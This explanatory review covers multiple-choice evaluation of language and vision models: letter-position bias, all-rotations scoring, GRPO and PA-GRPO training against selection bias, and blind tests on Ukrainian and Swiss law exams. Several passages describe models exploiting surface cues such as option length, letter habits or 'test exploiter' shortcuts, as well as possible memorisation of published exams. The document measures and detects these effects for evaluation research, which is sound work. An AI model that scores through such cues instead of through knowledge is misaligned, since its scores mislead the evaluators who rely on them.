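In October 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that training on WOVEN, their set of questions about how actions change a scene, also raised scores on many other benchmarks. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision model, on the full training set of 22,728 questions and another on about 2,000 camera-movement questions. Both versions learned from the correct answers, with each question shown in four option orders.

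Each version then had a second stage of training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model answers the same question several times, eight in this case, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward included a penalty for uneven letters:

```
reward = (1 if the letter is right, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × KL
KL     = Σ p(letter) × ln( p(letter) / 0.25 )
```

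Here p(letter) is that letter's share of the model's 64 most recent answers. KL is zero when the four shares are equal and 1.39 when every answer has the same letter. The penalty is therefore at most 0.14, much less than the reward for a right answer.

Training evened out the model's letter choices. On SPAR-Bench, the untrained model chose A for 64.0% of its answers and D for 4.2%, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly across the letters. After the first stage on the full set, every letter's share was between 23.0% and 27.2%. The penalty did not cause this change, because it applied only in the second stage. After that stage, the shares ranged from 19.9% to 31.4%.

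Fan and colleagues rescored all four trained models under the all-rotations rule to check whether the gains came from choosing answer letters more evenly. They used 150 two-option questions from SAT (a spatial reasoning benchmark), 800 four-option questions from ActionEQA about actions and their outcomes, and 261 four-option questions from SPAR-Bench about how a camera moved between two real images. The table gives scores in percent, with the gain over the untrained model in brackets. For SAT, the ordinary score is the average over both option orders.

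| Benchmark and rule | Untrained | Full set, stage 1 | Full set, both stages | Camera set, stage 1 | Camera set, both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT, ordinary | 57.3 | 68.3 (+11.0) | 67.7 (+10.3) | 69.7 (+12.3) | 66.3 (+9.0) |
| SAT, all rotations | 39.3 | 62.7 (+23.3) | 61.3 (+22.0) | 64.7 (+25.3) | 58.7 (+19.3) |
| ActionEQA, ordinary | 43.1 | 50.2 (+7.1) | 49.0 (+5.9) | 49.5 (+6.4) | 52.0 (+8.9) |
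| ActionEQA, all rotations | 25.6 | 35.4 (+9.8) | 34.2 (+8.6) | 32.8 (+7.1) | 35.5 (+9.9) |
| SPAR-Bench, ordinary | 26.4 | 41.8 (+15.3) | 39.5 (+13.0) | 54.8 (+28.4) | 55.9 (+29.5) |
| SPAR-Bench, all rotations | 0.4 | 20.3 (+19.9) | 19.5 (+19.2) | 30.7 (+30.3) | 36.0 (+35.6) |

WOVEN tested each gain by taking the difference between the two models' scores on every question and randomly reversing the signs of those differences many times. If training had made no difference, these reversals would often produce a gain as large as the real one. They rarely did, with p-values of at most 0.006 under ordinary scoring and below 0.001 under all rotations. The smallest gain under the strict rule was 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 10.0, which excludes zero.

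### Why the gains were larger under rotation

Fan and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the untrained model's letter preference, which lowered its score more under the strict rule. On SAT, for example, there are two options, so a model that flips its answer when they are swapped is right in exactly one order. Its all-rotations score is therefore its average accuracy minus half its flip rate.

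The untrained model flipped on 54 of the 150 questions, choosing A both times on 45 and B both times on 9. After the first stage on the full set, it flipped on only 17. Of the strict gain of 23.3 points, 11.0 therefore come from higher average accuracy and 12.3 from fewer flips.

This explanation isn't needed for the two four-option benchmarks. As on MMBench, removing the credit for guessing widens every gap by about a third. That would raise the average ordinary gain from 7.1 points to 9.4 on ActionEQA, and from 21.6 to 28.7 on SPAR-Bench. The actual strict gains are smaller, averaging 8.9 and 26.3.

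On SPAR-Bench, the untrained model had almost no accuracy above chance to lose under the strict rule. Picking letters in its usual proportions without looking at the options would have given it about 26.7% in the original order, and it scored 26.4%. Under the strict rule it passed one question out of 261, which is also what uniform random guessing would give.

### Whether the remaining gain comes from content

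Fan and colleagues infer that a gain that remains under rotation scoring comes from the content of the options. A letter habit alone can't earn more than the (1/K)^K chance level, which supports the inference, but it doesn't follow that the model learned the content during training. The untrained model may already have favored the right answer, but less strongly than it favored A, as Phi-3-mini did on the radiator question. Weakening the preference for A would then raise the strict score without adding knowledge.

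The SAT results are consistent with this. The untrained model got 37 questions wrong in both orders, and the trained models got 38 or 39 wrong in both, so the net gain came entirely from fewer flips. On SPAR-Bench, the untrained model showed no sign of hidden knowledge, so most of the gain there is probably new.

A separate experiment provides better evidence. Fan and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of 9,750 examples. All four sets had balanced letters and showed questions in several orders, but only one taught the correct effects of camera movements. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

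| Training set | SAT, all rotations | ActionEQA, all rotations | SPAR-Bench, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.3 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| Camera questions | 63.3 | 31.8 | 54.9 |
| Same questions, effects scrambled | 35.1 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| Same questions, directions reversed | 37.8 | 26.5 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary questions about photos | 44.0 | 22.6 | 21.8 |

If balanced letters or practice with reordered options were enough to explain the gain, the other three sets should have produced similar gains. The best of them raised the SAT score by 4.7 points, compared with 24.0 for the real camera questions. The ordinary photo questions are the fairest comparison, because the scrambled and reversed sets might also have damaged what the model already knew.

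Rotation also can't detect a shortcut based on content. Many WOVEN questions include an option showing the scene unchanged, which is usually wrong. The untrained model chose this option on 34% of one type of question, so it could have improved its accuracy just by learning to avoid it. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a model on that type alone and removed the option from a second type. Accuracy on the second type still rose from 28.5% to 93.3%. On a third type, where the unchanged scene is always the right answer, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 55.2%, which a habit of avoiding that option would have prevented.

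### Rewarding the same answer in every order

WOVEN's letter penalty discourages overusing a letter, but it doesn't check whether the model gives the same answer when the options move. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward that directly. Ordinary GRPO treats two orders of a question as unrelated prompts, so a model can do well in a favourable order without any penalty for failing in another. Their method, PA-GRPO, compares the answers from all the orders together:

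1. Show the question in five orders, the four rotations and the reverse of the original, and sample eight answers in each.
2. Convert the letters in the 40 answers to the option contents they refer to.
3. Give each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format.
4. Add 1 for answers that chose the most common content and subtract 1 for the others. If there is a tie for most common, subtract 1 from all of them.
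5. Subtract the average of the 40 rewards from each reward and divide by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

The agreement reward works well when the most common answer is right. The table shows the advantages, without the small adjustments, for the planet question, where Mercury is the right answer.

| The 40 answers | Mercury | Venus | Earth |
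| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 Mercury, 16 Venus | +0.82 | −1.22 | |
| 10 Mercury, 24 Venus, 6 Earth | +0.42 | +0.42 | −2.38 |
| 22 Venus, 18 Earth | | +0.90 | −1.11 |

In the second row, training favours each Venus answer exactly as much as each Mercury answer. In the third, every answer is wrong, and training favours Venus only because it is more common. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this general problem with GRPO, in which secondary rewards determine what training favours when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

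Zheng and colleagues trained three open models on questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answer when the options were reordered. They then tested the models on each multiple-choice question with its options in all 24 orders. Consistency in the table is the average share of those orders in which a model chose its most common answer. The ordinary GRPO models also trained on questions with reordered options, but without comparing answers across orders. All figures are percentages.

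| Model and benchmark | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO | Consistency: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 54.2 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 77.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 59.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
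| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 94.5 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary GRPO. The largest extra gain in consistency on these tests was for Qwen3-8B on GPQA, from 63.2% to 72.4%, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 42.3%. When Zheng and colleagues added only the agreement reward to ordinary GRPO, Llama became more consistent on all seven of their benchmarks but less accurate on five, by up to 1.2 points.

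### Training towards the all-rotations score

For multiple-choice questions, the paper's "consistent accuracy" is the share of questions where the model's most common answer is right, so it isn't the all-rotations score. In the other four benchmarks, the model picks the better of two responses, and Zheng and colleagues count a comparison as correct only if the model is right in both orders. Subtracting that score from the share of comparisons where the model made the same choice in both orders gives the share it got wrong both times. These are the results for Llama, in percent.

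| Benchmark | Right in both: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO | Wrong in both: untrained | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 22.2 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| JudgeBench | 6.1 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| PreferenceBench | 22.1 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench | 26.2 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 20.4 |

On RewardBench, PA-GRPO made Llama's choices 5.8 points more consistent than ordinary GRPO did, but 5.0 of those points came from consistently wrong answers. The strict score gives no credit for those, so it was only 0.8 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Some of the published figures disagree with each other by 2 to 4 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

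But the all-rotations score does give credit for lucky guesses that stay the same in every order. In the earlier example, a model that knows 60% of the answers and says A on the rest scores 70% on average and 60% when it must be right in every rotation. If training teaches it to pick one answer at random by its content for each unknown question, and to keep that answer in every order, it will be right on a quarter of those questions. Its all-rotations score then rises to 70% without any new knowledge, while its average stays at 70%.

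The strict score is therefore less informative for a model trained on agreement, and the average over rotations is more useful. On MT-Bench, PA-GRPO training raised Llama's strict score by 49.5 points over the untrained model. Average accuracy rose by 18.0 points, and the other 31.4 came from fewer flips (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Random guesses that stayed the same when the options were reordered could have produced those 31.4 points, but not the rise in average accuracy.

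The average doesn't show whether a model is guessing from clues in the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a recycling question where soda is the only drink option, so a model could pick it as the odd one out. A model that learns such a rule improves on both scores. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that ARC was among the benchmarks where models did especially well when given only the options, so high consistency on ARC-Challenge is weak evidence that a model understands the questions.

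An evaluator can also test a trained model on kinds of reordering that weren't in its training. PA-GRPO's training moved the contents of the options and kept the labels in place. The trained Llama model scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge when tested the same way, but 80.7% when only the labels moved and 80.9% when each option moved with its label. Unusual label orders might also lower the scores of a model without this training, and Zheng and colleagues don't report that model's scores on these two tests. The drop still suggests that some of the improvement is specific to the kind of reordering used in training.

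## A Ukrainian judges' exam answered without the questions

A model can pick the right option in every order without being shown the question. Ovcharov measured how often this happens on an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The commission that selects the country's judges published the questions and answers in July 2024, and these yielded 11,990 usable items with four options each.

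In the blind runs, models saw the four options without the question and had to choose the one most likely to be right. One of the hidden questions asks what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options, in translation, are:

- exercise property rights in protected intellectual-property results
- dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- perform minor everyday transactions
- perform various everyday transactions

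The third option is correct. The fourth is identical except that it has "various" where the law has "minor". A model that has memorized the wording of Ukraine's civil code could choose correctly without seeing the question.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was given each item's options without the question, in eight random orders. It chose the correct option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. It answered 1,419 items (11.8%) correctly all eight times, compared with 0.2 items expected by chance. For 29.3% of all items, it never chose the correct option.

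Eight random orders test a model slightly differently from four rotations, because for about 38% of items the right answer would never appear at one or more of the letters. A model that avoids those letters could still pass. But even under four rotations, random guessing would pass only about 47 items.

### Removing the letter preference

After the Haiku run, Ovcharov tested more models on about two thirds of the items, showing each item once with its options in the published order. The right answer is at A in 29.0% of these items. To correct for any gain from letter preference, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers that fell on each letter by the share of right answers at that letter, then added the four products. The sum is the accuracy the model would get from its letter preference alone.

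Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2% blind, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and that preference alone would earn 28.7%.

A further check on 400 items put the right answer at each letter in turn. A model that chose by letter alone would average 25% over the four placements. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35.7%, so both used the content of the options.

Sonnet also strongly favored some letters over others. Without the questions, its accuracy was 65.0% when the right answer was at D and 12.2% when it was at A, so it can't have been right at all four letters on more than 12.2% of the items. A strict score, which requires all four, would have hidden most of what Sonnet could work out from the options. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time at every letter, so its strict score could be much closer to its accuracy without the questions.

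### A cue that moves with the option

Rotation changes the letter beside an option but not its wording or length. Suppose a model always picks the longest option. Asked which of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars has the shortest year, it picks Mercury because that is the longest name. It answers A, D, C and B in the four rotations, and all four are right. If it is asked for the longest year instead, the correct answer is Mars, but the model still picks Mercury and is wrong in all four rotations.

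The model chooses the same option wherever it appears, so its flip rate is zero on both questions. The table compares this way of guessing with two others on the full Ukrainian question bank. Figures are percentages and ignore ties in length.

| The model | Original order | Rotation-averaged | All rotations | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always says A | 28.9 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| guesses evenly among four letters | 25 | 25 | 0.4 | 98.4 |
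| always picks the longest option | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 0 |

The longest-option rule gains only 2.8 points over chance in the original order, but its all-rotations score is about 70 times the chance level.

Answer length explains little of the models' success without the questions, since right answers are only 2.6 characters longer than wrong ones on average. Copying from statutes doesn't explain it either. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, and a guesser that relied on finding exactly one match would have scored 12.8%. Ovcharov concludes that the models recognise which option sounds like real law.

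Length matters much more on some other tests. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked GPT-4o to match photos of birds to descriptions that didn't name the species. It scored 71.2% when all four descriptions were long, 92.8% when only the right one was long, and 45.2% when only the right one was short. A long description also contains more details to check against the photo, which may account for some of the rise to 92.8%. The fall to 45.2% is better evidence of a length preference, because GPT-4o scored 62.8% when all four descriptions were short.

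In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same cue by editing 306 medical image questions so that the right option no longer stood out by its length or detail. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often.

### Filtering and rewriting the exam

To remove items that a model can answer blind, Ovcharov dropped every item that Haiku got right without the question at least five times out of eight. This left 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank. Haiku then scored 20.4% blind on them, which is below chance because the filter disproportionately kept items on which Haiku's preferred option is wrong.

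The filter worked much less well for stronger models. These are some of the blind results on the 8,128 remaining items:

| Model | Blind accuracy, % | Expected from letter preference, % | Excess, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
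| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering, only the top four in the table had an excess above 3.1 points. The filter did find items with cues, since GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the rejected ones without seeing the questions. But it left in many items that GPT-5.6 could answer this way and Haiku could not.

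The stronger models might have memorised the published exam. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it, since nobody could derive its wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither did better on those items in the blind test. Memorisation therefore probably explains little of their success, though Ovcharov didn't run this check on GPT-5.6.

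Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. Sonnet's blind score on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, because a model could learn to avoid the option that looks best. That seems too strong, since choosing at random among the three options Sonnet rejected would score only 27.7%, although a cleverer rule might do better.

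Another approach is to filter the questions with every model in the comparison. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed each question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks remained. Lucky guesses may explain many of the removals, because three models guessing at random on four-option questions would remove 58% of them. If removal required a model to answer correctly without the image in all four rotations, random guessing would remove only 1.2%. MMBench's text-only filter used this stricter condition, and GPT-4 scored 2.9% without the images after filtering. The stricter condition, however, keeps questions whose text gives partial cues to the answer.

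### The Swiss exam

Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 four-option items from LEXam, a benchmark built from law exams at the University of Zurich. GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the questions and Sonnet scored 64.2%, but both scored 22.8% without them.

The difference lies in what the options contain. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) puts the legal statements in the question and makes each option a combination of their numerals, such as "i and iii". Without the question, a model has only numerals and no legal claim to recognise. The longest option in the set has 33 characters.

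This format does not rule out every cue. Fan, Ni and their co-authors drew the wrong combinations at random. If they had made each one by changing a single statement in the right answer, the right combination would often have been most like the others, and a model could have learned to pick it. The 22.8% is also slightly below chance (95% interval 20.8% to 24.9%), so the models may have mildly preferred combinations that were usually wrong.

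### Whether blind success is a fault

Choosing the right option without seeing the question can take real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gives about 25%. They also read the reasoning in 180 answers from three of the models. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option.

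Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but these results are a good reason not to treat every correct answer given without the question as a trick. On the Ukrainian exam, recognising "minor everyday transactions" as the legal phrase takes some knowledge of the law, though not the ability to apply it to a question, which a judge needs. Ovcharov did not test lawyers on the options alone, so we don't know how well people would do.

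A blind score matters more on image and video tests, which are meant to measure what a model can see. The models tested on *MedQA-MM*'s source questions averaged 62.6% with the image, question text and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. They could get most of their full score without the image, but not without the question text.

### Running both tests

Rotation tests whether a model's answer follows the content of the options. A run without the question or image tests whether the model needs it. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on video benchmarks with the options shuffled and, separately, with the video removed. These are four of their six benchmarks, with scores in percent:

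| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled once | No video | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 80.2 | 47.6 | 20.0 |
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 87.1 | 40.3 | 20.0 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 25.0 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 83.9 | 37.8 | 31.6 |

Shuffling hardly changed the scores, although gains and losses on individual questions could have cancelled out. Gemini scored more than twice chance on EgoSchema without seeing any video, which is a reason to doubt the benchmark that readers would miss if they saw only the first two columns.

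For the ordinary run, the evaluator can compare the all-rotations score with the average. For the blind run, the average is more useful, because Sonnet's results show that a strict score can hide a cue behind a letter preference. The combinations then mean roughly this:

| With the question and image | Blind average | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High average, high all-rotations score | Near chance | The answers follow content, and the model needs what the evaluator removed |
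| High average, high all-rotations score | Well above chance | The answers follow content, but the model can get some of them without what the evaluator removed |
| Average well above chance, much lower all-rotations score | Near chance | The model needs what the evaluator removed, but its answers are unstable |
| Average well above chance, much lower all-rotations score | Well above chance | The answers are unstable, and some of the success may come from cues |
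| Average about the same as the blind average | Well above chance | The question or image adds little to the model's score |

A blind result applies only to the model that produced it, so evaluators need to repeat the test for each new model. The result also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. An evaluator who uses only that prompt could underestimate how much a model can do without the image.

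On a sample of 400 filtered Ukrainian items, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the questions and 52.4% without them, so it must have needed the question for at least 43% of the items. It may still use the question on items that it can answer without it, so the blind score also isn't the share of the ordinary score that the model failed to earn.
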